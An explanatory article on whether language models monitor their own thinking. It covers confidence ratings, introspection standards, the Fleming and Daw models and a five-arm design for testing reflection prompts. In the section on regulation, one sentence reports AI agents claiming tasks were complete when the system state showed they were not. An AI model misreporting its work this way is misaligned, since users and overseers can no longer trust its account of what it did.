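# Comparing Human and AI Metacognition: Do Prompts for Reflection Produce Monitoring or Only More Answering?

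## What metacognition is, and why asking for it may not produce it

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. A student monitors her thinking when she judges that she has not understood a page, and regulates it when she rereads the page because of that judgment. Psychologists have studied these abilities since the 1970s, at first mostly in children and in memory tasks. In about 2023, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) began to study in earnest whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have them too.

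A metacognitive prompt is an instruction to reflect, judge confidence, check or plan. Such a prompt is usually enough to get fitting text from a model, such as a paragraph of self-criticism, a percentage or a list of possible slips. That text could express an evaluation the model formed of its own work, or it could come from the same process that answers any other question, applied to a question about the model.

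### Two levels of thinking

The field's usual starting point is the developmental psychologist John Flavell's 1979 description of metacognition as knowledge and cognition about cognitive phenomena. He included what people know about thinking in general, such as that the gist of a story is easier to remember than its wording, and the passing sense that a task is going well or badly.

A decade later, Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, gave the idea a structure that researchers still use. They divided thinking into an object-level, where the work on the task happens, and a meta-level, which contains a running model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level. Control, psychologists' usual word for regulation, runs the other way, with the meta-level starting an activity, keeping it going or stopping it. Nelson and Narens compared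 the two flows to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. By design, the object-level has no model of the meta-level, so two processes that model each other would not fit the framework.

Either flow can also occur without the other. Control needs a separate source of information because sending an instruction down doesn't return any. A language model could have monitoring without control if it held a good estimate of its chances of success but never acted on it. It could also change course for reasons unrelated to any estimate.

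Much of the later literature, including most of the work on AI, uses the terms "first-order process" and "second-order process" instead. A first-order process works on the task itself, such as finding an answer, while a second-order process works on a representation of a first-order process or its result.

Cognition and metacognition are easier to separate in theory than in a person at work. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, describes a student preparing for an exam who reads, connects the material with what she already knows, fills gaps by inference and tries to memorise, while also monitoring and directing all of this. Her outward activity does not show which process is which. Flavell had used a similar example. A student senses that she does not know a chapter well enough for tomorrow's test, so she rereads it to learn it, which is ordinary cognition. Later she wonders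 whether she knows it and quizzes herself to find out, which is metacognition. But Flavell added that quizzing oneself can serve either aim, and can achieve both whichever was intended. Rereading can also serve either to learn the chapter or to check whether one has learned it.

Nelson and Narens relied on people's reports about their own minds, but treated them as data to be explained and did not assume they were accurate. They compared this to how a specialist in optics studies a telescope, to learn both what it shows accurately and how it distorts. The distortions in self-reports can be large. In one of their experiments, people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, and then recalled 49% of the items. The same caution applies to reports that machines give about themselves.

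### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, often with some randomness, appends it to the text and repeats. To compute these probabilities, the model produces activations, which are long lists of numbers, for each token at each successive layer. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, the computation at one token can use activations at earlier tokens but not later ones. Developers first train the model to predict a large amount of mostly human writing, then to give responses that people or automatic checks rate highly.

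Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is text that comes before the final answer. The model generates the trace's tokens the same way as any others, and each becomes input for the tokens that follow. A trace can therefore improve an answer merely by giving the model more computation and more intermediate results to work from. The words "Wait, let me check that" are likely at certain points in a solution, and after writing them the model may either check its work or just continue the solution.

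Token probabilities measure how well a word fits its surroundings, so they indicate a model's confidence in a claim only to some extent. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word fits but the sentence is false. A model can also state its confidence in words, but the stated number is itself made of tokens with their own probabilities. A model that writes "85%" may have given "85" a probability of 0.3 and "90" a probability of 0.25, and nothing in the procedure forces the stated number to agree with the probability of the answer it refers to. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that measures based on token probabilities tend to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones better than its stated confidence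 does.

### Three origins for "85%"

Suppose a quiz question asks for the capital of Canada and a model answers "Ottawa". The user then types "How sure are you?" and the model writes "85%".

The confidence a model states may be a habit of speech. People who are asked how sure they are tend to give round, high figures, and the training text is full of them. When Xiong and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, the stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. This resemblance to human speech is only suggestive. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, using models whose training data is public. For each test question, they retrieved ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for confidence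 and the number given in reply. They estimated each text's influence by comparing how training on it would change the model with how training on the model's own confidence reply would. In OLMo2-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, texts about the subject were more influential 78 times for every 100 times that generic confidence talk was. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, texts about the subject were more influential 142 times for every 100.

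So the influence of training text that expresses confidence varies even between closely related models, and the estimates for single texts are noisy. Such influence also doesn't prove that a model ignores its own answer when it reports confidence. Any speaker has to learn how people use percentages, and a model that learned the form of the reply from unrelated conversations could still base the figure on its own answer.

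A second possibility is that the model bases the number on the question alone. Questions about the capitals of large countries look easy, and a model could write "85%" for that reason, even if it had answered "Toronto". *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) tested for this by swapping answers. Two small models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, generated up to 30 answers to each question. The study then compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible confidence ratings when one answer was replaced with another. For a large share of the pairs, these probabilities hardly changed. The study also traced attention, the mechanism by which the computation at one token draws on earlier ones, and found that the rating drew less on the answer than on the question.

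A model can be right to give two different answers similar ratings, since both may be wrong and deserve a low one. But these models' ratings also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Across three sets of questions, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one was between 50% and 56%, and ratings unrelated to correctness would give 50%. Training explains at least part of the problem, because after Seo and colleagues trained Llama further on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, this chance rose from 56% to 77% on the trivia questions.

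Judging a question by how it looks is reasonable, and people do it too. Nelson and Narens describe how a person can take less time to say whether she will be able to recall an answer than to recall it, somewhat like a game-show contestant who buzzes before finding the answer. But if a model relies only on how the question looks, an outsider who had seen only the question could make much the same estimate.

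The remaining possibility, and the one most people have in mind when they ask, is that the model computes something like an evaluation of its answer while producing "Ottawa", or just after, and the later "85%" draws on it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence of this in Gemma 3 27B, a larger and newer relative of the Gemma model above. Activations at the line break directly after the answer already carried information about the later rating, before the model had processed any request for one. When the researchers replaced those activations in a question with a high rating with the ones from a question with a low rating, the rating fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Gemma 3's ratings also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than Gemma 2's. A right answer was rated above a wrong one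 about 71% of the time, against 53% for Gemma 2 on trivia questions from the same collection. The two teams worded their requests for confidence differently, so size and version may not explain the whole gap. Neither result can be assumed to hold for language models in general.

A model can evaluate its answer without evaluating whether the answer is true. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to components inside the model that respond to the answer it has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct. In a small Qwen model, replacing one wrong answer with another plausible wrong answer of the same type lowered the measured confidence. A model might therefore give "Ottawa" and "Toronto" different confidence scores for reasons unrelated to which city is the capital of Canada.

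### First-order or second-order

Even when a stated confidence number depends on the answer, it could be produced in two ways, a distinction Kumaran and colleagues take from research on decisions in people and animals. On a first-order account, confidence is a readout of the same signals that produced the answer, so if "Ottawa" had a high token probability, the stated number is high. On a second-order account, a separate computation evaluates the answer using partly independent signals. Only a second-order system can answer "Toronto" and then recognise from its own signals that this was probably wrong, because in a first-order system whatever favoured "Toronto" also raised confidence in it.

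Steyvers and Peters write that human confidence is usually thought to rest on a second-order representation, and they doubt that language models form one unless a prompt asks for it or the design provides it. The Gemma 3 result is evidence against the need for a prompt, since the evaluation existed before the request. Kumaran and colleagues read the result as support for a second-order account, partly because the activations predicted the ratings much better than token probabilities did, though they leave open whether the process is introspection in any stronger sense. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are generally more sceptical of such readings. They point out that first-order and second-order processes can produce identical self-reports, and that because every computation in a model runs over its activations, a report's dependence on them does little to show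 which kind of process produced it.

### A word in loose use

*Metacognition in LLMs*, a July 2026 survey of the field by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), observes that papers on language models often use "metacognition" to mean simply reflecting on an output and revising it, especially in reasoning tasks. This fits the psychological concept only loosely. The survey found no agreed definition. One group of researchers means the ability to evaluate one's competence from internal representations, while another means maintaining performance by switching strategy when the task changes. A third uses "meta-reasoning" for a set-up in which the model is told to judge a solution, find the faulty step and explain the error. The survey adopts a broad sense to cover all of this work, which is reasonable for a survey but would be a poor basis for a test, because testers must decide beforehand what would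 count as metacognition.

Revision is the usage most likely to mislead. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Canada answers "Toronto", the user writes "Check your answer", and the model changes its answer to "Ottawa". It may have detected an error, in which case monitoring led to regulation, as Nelson and Narens described. But it may also have answered the question again, with more text to work from, and happened to get it right. Or it may have changed its answer because people in its training conversations seldom asked for a check when the answer was right, in which case it would be just as likely to change "Ottawa" if asked to check again.

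## Deciding what would count as metacognition before testing

A tester who waits for the results before defining "metacognition" can count almost anything as a success. Suppose a model asked to reflect on its answer "Ottawa" writes a thoughtful paragraph, states 90% confidence in the answer and leaves it unchanged. One reader will credit the model with metacognition because of the paragraph, another because 90% was a sensible figure, and a third will ask how the model arrived at that figure. These readers disagree more about what the word means than about the model. "The model has metacognition" can stand for at least five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

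### Five claims

The easiest claim to establish is that a model produces reflective wording, or text that reads like reflection, because a tester only has to read the reply. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the description most likely imitated how human writers talk about their work.

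A model's evaluations track correctness if they vary with whether its answers are right. Testing for this requires many questions with known answers and a rating from the model for each answer it gives. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes calibration (whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time) from sensitivity (whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones). A model that gets 80% of questions right and always writes "80%" has perfect calibration but no sensitivity, so its ratings would not help someone decide which answers to double-check.

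Use in behaviour, or regulation, means that the model checks a step, asks for help or stops because of its evaluation. The evidence has to come from these actions, and the tester must also show that the evaluation caused them. Van Duijn and colleagues say that evidence for regulation is more limited than evidence for tracking, and find that models often do not use monitoring signals to regulate their behaviour. They mention AI agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer system showed otherwise.

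Privileged access is knowledge of one's own state that an outside observer could not reach in the same way. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give the example of hunger, which you can recognize without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face, your words or a medical measurement. They propose a strict definition for language models, under which a model has privileged access to information if it can recover that information because its internal states encode it, but an observer who has only its input and output texts cannot reliably do so. A test therefore needs an outside observer to compare the model with.

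The last claim, second-order representation, is that the model has an internal state that is about another of its states. "My answer was a guess" is about the process that produced the answer, whereas "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" is about Canada. No single score can establish this claim, which requires tests in which first-order and second-order processes would behave differently, and probably an examination of the model's internals.

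The claims are not a series in which each includes the ones before it. A report can track correctness without privileged access, as when a model gives high ratings to questions that look easy, which anyone else could also do. Similarly, *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study* (Koriat, 1997) notes that one person's predictions of what she will remember also predict moderately well what another person will remember, possibly because the same items are hard for everyone.

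A model can have privileged access without using it. Its activations might contain a reliable sign of error that nobody could recover from the text, while the model neither mentions the error nor corrects it. A second-order representation can also be inaccurate, as when a model represents its answer as a guess when it wasn't one. Each of these claims therefore needs a separate test.

### The case for a strict standard

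Singh and colleagues set one of the most demanding standards in recent work. They use a strong notion of introspection, in which a system knows its own states by representing them, and argue that two conditions follow from it.

Metacognition requires privileged access to the state being reported. If the input alone is enough to work out the correct report, the model may be predicting how a system like itself would respond to that input, so a correct report would not be evidence that it used the state it describes.

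But privileged access is not sufficient, since everything a language model writes depends on its activations. Singh and colleagues give the example of sentiment analysis, where a model judges whether a text is positive or negative by reading out its own hidden states. Nobody calls this introspection. A less obvious case is self-simulation. A model asked whether its answer to some question would begin with a vowel could compute the answer internally and then read off the first letter. An outsider who saw only the question would not have that answer, so the access is privileged, but the model has only answered the question and looked at the result.

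Singh and colleagues say that second-order representation distinguishes introspection from ordinary use of internal states. They compare it to reflection, a feature of some programming languages. Ordinary programs use values held in memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. Every transformer uses its activations in the ordinary way, but it is an open question whether any transformer also forms second-order representations of them.

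Accurate reports are not enough to answer that question. Researchers can alter a model's activations while it processes text, which may increase their overall size. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever this size passes a threshold. The rule could detect tampering very reliably, but it would respond only to the size and would trigger at the same times whatever message it printed.

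Singh and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that would be stronger, though still not conclusive. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, not just one. Other processes in the model should use it as information about the model's processing, for example to hedge an answer. And it should be separable from the cue that normally triggers it, which testers can check by creating large activations without tampering, and tampering without creating large activations. They admit they have no direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

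The argument that privileged access is not enough for introspection seems right, since otherwise every output of a language model would count as introspective. Whether privileged access is necessary depends more on whether we start from introspection or metacognition. A student who rereads her exam answer and realises she was guessing has evaluated her own thinking from a page anybody could read. It would be odd to deny that this is metacognition, even if it isn't introspection in the strong sense. A model that finds a mistake by rereading its reasoning trace does much the same thing.

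### Lighter standards

Comșa and Shanahan require much less. They count a self-report as introspection if it is accurate about the model's inner workings and a causal link connects those workings to the report. The elephant poem fails because imitation explains the description better than any such link. In their successful example, a model correctly judges whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, is high or low. The temperature affects the report through the model's own text, which becomes more erratic at high temperatures.

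Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a feverish person's temperature while she sleeps and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she then says she has a fever, her report is accurate and her fever caused it, but she has not introspected. They also object on practical grounds that if a model judges itself by a method that would work equally well for anyone else, its self-report offers nothing that an external evaluator could not provide.

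Song and colleagues propose instead that introspection must be more reliable than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computing or less. In the definition Aoki and colleagues use, the observer sees only the texts. An observer with access to the activations might recover the same information as the model, but only by using more computing than introspection does. The model would then fail the strict requirement that "nobody else could know" but still pass the test of Song and colleagues. Privilege is relative to an observer, so a tester has to state what the observer may see, how often the observer may question the model and how much computing the observer may use.

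Other definitions are functional. They classify a signal by what it does and leave open how the system produces it. In much work on confidence, a signal counts as monitoring if it separates right answers from wrong ones. The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish give a stricter definition, which Comșa and Shanahan quote. They define introspection as a process by which a system represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its ongoing behaviour. This definition does not require the system to have privileged access to those states.

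The right standard depends on how the result will be used. A clinic choosing which of a model's answers to send to a doctor needs sensitivity, and may not care whether the ratings come from the model's internals or from the question's surface features. Someone who hopes to learn things from a model's reports that no outside check could reveal needs privileged access. Saying that a model "is aware of its own uncertainty" is a claim about representation, which good ratings alone cannot support.

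### Would people pass?

Much of what people know about their own minds might not meet the strict standard. Koriat studied judgments of learning, in which people who have just studied an item estimate how likely they are to remember it. An older hypothesis held that they directly sense the strength of the memory. Koriat argued that they infer it from three kinds of cues. Some come from the material, such as how closely two words are related, and others from the conditions of study, such as the number of repetitions. The third kind, which he called mnemonic cues, comes from the person's own experience, such as how easily an item comes to mind.

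The mistakes people make fit this account. In one experiment that Koriat describes, people studied pairs of related words until they had recalled them twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them eight times. They later remembered the unrelated pairs better, but had predicted the opposite. *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others* (Wei, Soderstrom and Meade, 2025) reports that in Koriat's own work, recall rose from 55% to 85% over repeated rounds of study while predictions rose only from 50% to 65%. People also expect to remember words in large type better than words in small type, although size makes little difference to memory. *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically Through Beliefs* reports that they do so even after an experimenter tells them that size makes no difference.

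Wei and colleagues find that most of the evidence favours inference, though some brain-imaging studies support direct access by showing that regions active during recall are also active when people judge their learning. Inference can still involve privileged access, because mnemonic cues are private. An observer can see that a word pair is related, but not how quickly the second word came to the learner's mind. Koriat found that people rely more on mnemonic cues with practice. Someone who predicts good recall whenever a word comes quickly therefore has a kind of privileged access. It is harder to say whether she also has a second-order representation, since "rate it high if it comes quickly" closely resembles the rule for reporting tampering when activations pass a threshold.

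People's explanations of their choices are even less reliable. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that when people say what influenced a judgment, they often rely on a general theory of what would plausibly influence it, not a memory of the process. In one study, summarised in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, passers-by evaluated items of clothing in a row. They chose the right-most item far too often, even though the researchers had randomised the order. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson thought that when people's explanations are correct, it is because the general theory happens to fit the case. This matters for tests of models because it means a correct explanation does not prove introspection.

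*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) gives a good reply to part of this. It argues that the clothing study tested whether people knew the causes of a decision, whereas introspection concerns the process of deciding. A shopper might not know that an item's position swayed her but still know that she was comparing fabrics. The same distinction applies to prompts. A model has to identify causes to answer "Why did you choose that answer?" but evaluate a result to answer "How likely is that answer to be right?", so failing at one is little evidence about the other.

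The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds a more general view, which Singh and colleagues mention as an alternative to their own starting point. On his inferential account, people learn about their own minds through the same interpretive processes they use to understand others. If he is right, requiring direct inspection of one's own states would rule out much of human self-knowledge along with that of machines.

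Singh and colleagues reply that they are addressing only the claim that language models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own hidden states, beyond ordinary processing, and are not trying to define all self-knowledge. They accept that the inferential view is easier to satisfy, but say that it isn't what people mean when they announce that introspective awareness has emerged in a model. That is fair, and anyone making the strong claim should have to meet the strong standard, whether or not humans would meet it. But using that standard limits what can be concluded when a model fails. The paper's abstract concludes that current evidence does not establish "metacognitive monitoring" in language models, omitting the word "strong" that appears elsewhere in the paper. Psychologists routinely count judgments of learning as monitoring even though they believe these judgments rest on cues,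 so the conclusion is too broad in the ordinary sense of monitoring.

### Where first-order and second-order confidence come apart

To design tests on which the two kinds of process behave differently, we need to be able to say how they differ. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) works out the difference mathematically for simple decisions. In its task, a system judges whether something is moving left or right. Noisy evidence produces a decision signal, *x*, and the system chooses "right" if *x* is above zero. It then uses a confidence signal, *y*, to estimate the probability that the choice was correct.

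In the first-order model, *y* and *x* are the same signal. If the signal averages +1 for rightward movement and −1 for leftward movement, with a standard deviation of 1, and both directions are equally common, confidence equals 1/(1 + e^(−2|x|)). This is 50% when *x* is zero and higher otherwise, because evidence that favoured the other option would have changed the choice too.

A postdecisional model adds new evidence after the choice, so *y* is *x* plus that evidence. If the new evidence favors the other option strongly enough, confidence in the choice drops below 50% and the system has detected a probable error.

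In the second-order model, *x* and *y* are separate noisy samples of the same event, with correlation ρ. The part of the system that computes confidence has no access to *x*, so it uses the confidence signal *y* and the choice *a* to infer what *x* probably was. The probability of a direction *w*, given *y* and *a*, is proportional to P(*w* | *y*) × P(*a* | *y*, *w*). The first term is the probability that the movement was in direction *w* given *y* alone, and the second is the probability that the system would choose *a* given *y* and movement in that direction.

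If both signals have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.6, and the system has chosen "right" but *y* is −1, the confidence signal alone gives a 12% probability of rightward movement. The choice of "right" is also some evidence of rightward movement, and including it raises the probability to 34%. The system still rates its choice as probably wrong, but with less certainty than if it had used only the confidence signal. If *y* is zero, it favours neither direction, and the choice alone brings confidence to 69%.

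Fleming and Daw compared the models on three patterns. In many experiments, confidence rises with the strength of the evidence when people are right and falls with it when they are wrong. All three models produce this pattern, so it can't distinguish between them. Error detection rules out the simplest first-order model but not the postdecisional one. Only the second-order model predicts that making a choice changes confidence. Under that model, people who rate their confidence after choosing should separate right from wrong answers better than people who rate it before.

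One experiment with anagrams found this improvement. Overall confidence was also lower after choosing, as the model predicts, but not by a statistically significant amount. *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance*, however, reports that people's ratings were no better at separating right from wrong decisions when they had made an overt response than when they had decided without acting. People made a decision in both conditions, though, so they may have used it in both when rating their confidence. Human judgments can also look more metacognitive than they are. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* reports that people's ratings of their control over an outcome varied with sensory noise, as a second-order model would predict, but that a first-order model was enough to explain the ratings.

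Second-order computation in this sense does not require privileged access. Fleming and Daw introduce their model with two people, one who decides and one who rates the decision, and then apply the same equations to a single person. The model also allows for poor self-knowledge, because a second-order system will miss most of its mistakes if *y* is very noisy or so closely tied to *x* that it repeats the same errors.

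If a language model answers "Toronto" and then rates its confidence in that answer at 20%, the low rating counts against the simplest first-order account. But the model did more computation while processing its answer and the request for a rating, and this could have supplied new evidence, as in the postdecisional model. An effect of the model's own choice on its rating is also harder to interpret than in people. Everything a model writes becomes part of its input, so "Toronto" could change a later rating in the same way as any other text. A tester would need to show that the model treats the answer as evidence about its own processing, for instance by comparing the effect with that of the same answer attributed to someone else.

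### Matching tests to claims

Before running anything, a tester can write down the claim, the most plausible alternative and a result that would favour one over the other.

| Claim | Rival explanation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective wording that describes what the model did | The model imitates the way people describe their thinking | Compare the steps in the description with what the model did or could have done |
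| Tracking of correctness | The model gives similar ratings to everything, and they match its average accuracy | Check whether right answers receive higher ratings than wrong ones |
| Use in behaviour | The model responds to the question's apparent difficulty or to the wording of the prompt | Change the evaluation while keeping the question and prompt the same, and see whether the behaviour changes |
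| Privileged access | The model relies on cues in the text that anyone could use | Give an outside observer the same text and a stated computing budget, and compare accuracy |
| Second-order representation | A first-order signal, or a single cue such as the size of the activations, triggers the report | Vary the cue and the state separately, look for effects that only a second-order model predicts, and examine the internals |

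## Testing whether a reflection prompt does more than an ordinary prompt

A tester can study a reflection prompt the way a medical trial studies a drug, by giving the model the prompt on some runs and something else on others, then comparing the results. Most work on metacognitive prompting compares the prompt with a bare question or a request to reason step by step. This shows whether the prompt is useful, but not whether the model monitored its own work, because a reflection prompt changes several other things too.

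### What the prompts ask for

Yuqing Wang and Yun Zhao introduced staged metacognitive prompting in 2023, using prompts they wrote by hand. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), they drew inspiration from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, and from self-consistency, which asks the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. Their prompt takes the model through five stages in one reply: restating the question, making a preliminary judgment, reassessing that judgment, deciding on an answer and stating its confidence.

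In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) object that these stages rest on intuition about how people reflect. They based their own prompts on the work of the psychologist Ann Brown, who divided the regulation of thinking into planning, monitoring and evaluation. For maths problems, they prompt the model to classify the problem, outline its steps before calculating, and predict the kind of answer, such as a positive number below 100. The model then carries out the plan, stops to check any step that seems complex, and compares the result with its prediction.

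"Review your answer" prompts come after the model has answered. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) told models to assume that the answer could be right or wrong, report any serious problems, and answer again. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside information about whether its first answer was right.

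Another approach uses the system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to a whole conversation. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts that describe the model as an agent with high metacognitive sensitivity. Some versions add examples of how to express uncertainty.

### Other reasons for a better score

All but the last of these prompts reliably make a model write much more, and extra text alone can improve an answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested three small Qwen models on school maths problems. One step-by-step solution took about 300 tokens, while three rounds of self-criticism and rewriting took about 1,400 to 1,800.

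The prompts also contain advice. "Outline your steps before calculating" is a good way to solve a maths problem, whether or not the solver can monitor its own work. Some prompts also add information about the task that the original prompt left out. Huang and colleagues reran an experiment in which a model had to write text that met a set of requirements. Self-correction raised its score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the feedback prompt explained the requirements more fully than the original prompt had. When they moved this explanation into the original prompt, the model scored 81.8 before any self-correction, and self-correction then lowered its score to 75.1.

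A review prompt also gives the model another attempt, which may succeed by luck. Some experiments add to this advantage by using the answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer is right, so the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one. With the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Huang and colleagues found that without it, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds of self-correction.

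Accuracy can also hide what a prompt did. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the recovery rate *R*, the share of wrong answers that revision puts right, from the harm rate *H*, the share of right answers that it spoils. If *A* is the accuracy before revision, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*.

Suppose a model corrects 40% of its wrong answers and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rises by 17.5 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but falls by half a point if it starts at 90%, although it is just as good at revising.

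Simply answering again can produce a recovery rate well above the harm rate, even without monitoring. A model that solves one problem nine times out of ten will usually repeat a right answer, while on a problem it solves four times out of ten, a second attempt will often correct a wrong one. The two rates are therefore weak evidence of monitoring until the tester has also measured them for a second attempt without reflection.

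### An experiment with five arms

The following design separates these explanations. Every question goes through all five arms.

- Plain answer: the model answers the question.
- Ordinary reasoning: the model works through the question at length in a single pass, with no request to check or reflect.
- Second attempt: the model sees its plain answer and a request to write another solution.
- Reflection: the model sees its plain answer and the reflection prompt.
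- Swapped answer: the model gets the same reflection prompt, but the tester has secretly replaced its plain answer with a different one.

The last four arms should use about the same number of tokens, including any reasoning trace. All five should contain the same information about the task, so that the reflection prompt gives no hints.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. After the reflection prompt, it changes 40 of its right answers to wrong ones. It also changes 150 of its 300 wrong answers, 120 of them to right ones, so its accuracy rises from 70% to 78%. In the swapped-answer arm, the tester supplies a wrong answer to each question the model got right and the right answer to each question it got wrong. The table, whose numbers are also invented, shows what would happen if a single explanation accounted for the whole gain.

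| Explanation of the gain | Ordinary reasoning | Second attempt | Reflection | Swapped: wrong answers changed | Swapped: right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More text | 78% | 78% | 78% | 94% | 40% |
| Another attempt | 70% | 78% | 78% | 94% | 40% |
| Reaction to how hard the question looks | 70% | 70% | 78% | 6% | 50% |
| Evaluation of the answer | 70% | 70% | 78% | most, say 90% | most, say 85% |

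If the gain comes from more text or another attempt, the model solves each question again and ignores the answer it was given. It then correctly answers 660 of the 700 questions it can usually solve (94%), but only 40% of the other 300, even though the tester has just supplied the right answers to them.

A model that reacts to how hard a question looks is easy to mistake for one that monitors its answers, because it revises its answers to hard-looking questions, which it tends to get wrong. Giving the model wrong answers to easy questions and right answers to hard ones reveals the difference. A model that reacts to apparent difficulty keeps nearly all the wrong answers and changes half the right ones.

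A model that evaluates the answers it is shown should replace most of the wrong ones and keep most of the right ones. This includes right answers it could not find by itself, since recognising a solution is often easier than finding one. A model that sticks with whatever it is shown would keep the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

Real results will be mixed, and even a clear result for evaluation supports only two of the five claims: that the model tracks correctness and that it uses this information in its behaviour. In the swapped-answer arm, the software sends the model an edited conversation, and the model computes its activations from the edited text. This arm therefore can't show whether the model retained anything from producing its original answer.

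The swap needs care because the model can discover it by rereading if the original answer stays in the conversation. The model may also accept a false statement about itself out of deference to the user. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) uses a related design, in which fifteen models choose between two responses and are then told they preferred the other one. Two control conditions report the choice correctly, one with pressure to reconsider and one without.

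The tester should also present the swapped answer as the model's own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to keep an earlier answer labelled as its own, but not one labelled as another model's. If the labels differed between arms, this bias alone could make their results differ.

Correcting a swapped answer and noticing the swap are different reactions, and the *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) scores them separately. The benchmark secretly replaces a word in a model's own reply. Its judges then record whether the reply remarks on the odd word, whether it still answers the question correctly, whether it becomes incoherent, and whether it states outright that someone substituted a word.

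Finally, the tester has to confirm that the intervention took place. In Mirzaei's experiment, a method called Reflexion prompted the model to check whether its answer was correct and allowed a retry only if the model answered no. The smallest model answered yes every time, so it never reflected. In one of Zhang's runs, the model OLMo-3-7B got 533 of 1,319 problems right before and after review. Its review responses kept 869 answers, and the software kept another 432 by default.

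### What Think² tested

Elenjical and colleagues tested their prompts on two models with about eight billion parameters each. Llama 3 answers directly by default, while Qwen3 writes a reasoning trace first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the four prompts they compared.

| Task | Llama: plain | Llama: step by step | Llama: Brown's phases | Qwen: plain | Qwen: step by step | Qwen: Brown's phases |
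|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 80.7 | 78.0 | 69.6 | 91.7 | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| Predicting a program's output | 5.3 | 25.6 | 5.1 | 55.5 | 55.8 | 55.9 |
| Writing short programs | 64.6 | 69.8 | 66.5 | 74.9 | 85.3 | 79.4 |
| Resisting common myths | 49.6 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
| Reviewing an earlier answer | 52.9 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 79.0 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Competition maths | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

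For Llama, Brown's phases did much worse than step-by-step reasoning on four of the six tasks. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that the elaborate instructions distracted a model with no training in long reasoning. For Qwen, the phases beat step-by-step reasoning on five tasks by at most a point, but lost by almost six points on writing programs. The fourth prompt, Wang and Zhao's five stages, tied with Brown's phases when Qwen reviewed earlier answers and beat them by more than two points on common myths. These accuracy results give little support to the idea that following a psychological theory makes a prompt work better.

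The evidence for the phases comes more from human ratings. Volunteers at the researchers' institute compared 580 pairs of replies from Qwen without knowing which prompt had produced which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the replies written with Brown's phases 84% of the time for both trustworthiness and self-awareness. When the comparison was with step-by-step reasoning alone, the figures were 82% for trustworthiness and 83% for self-awareness.

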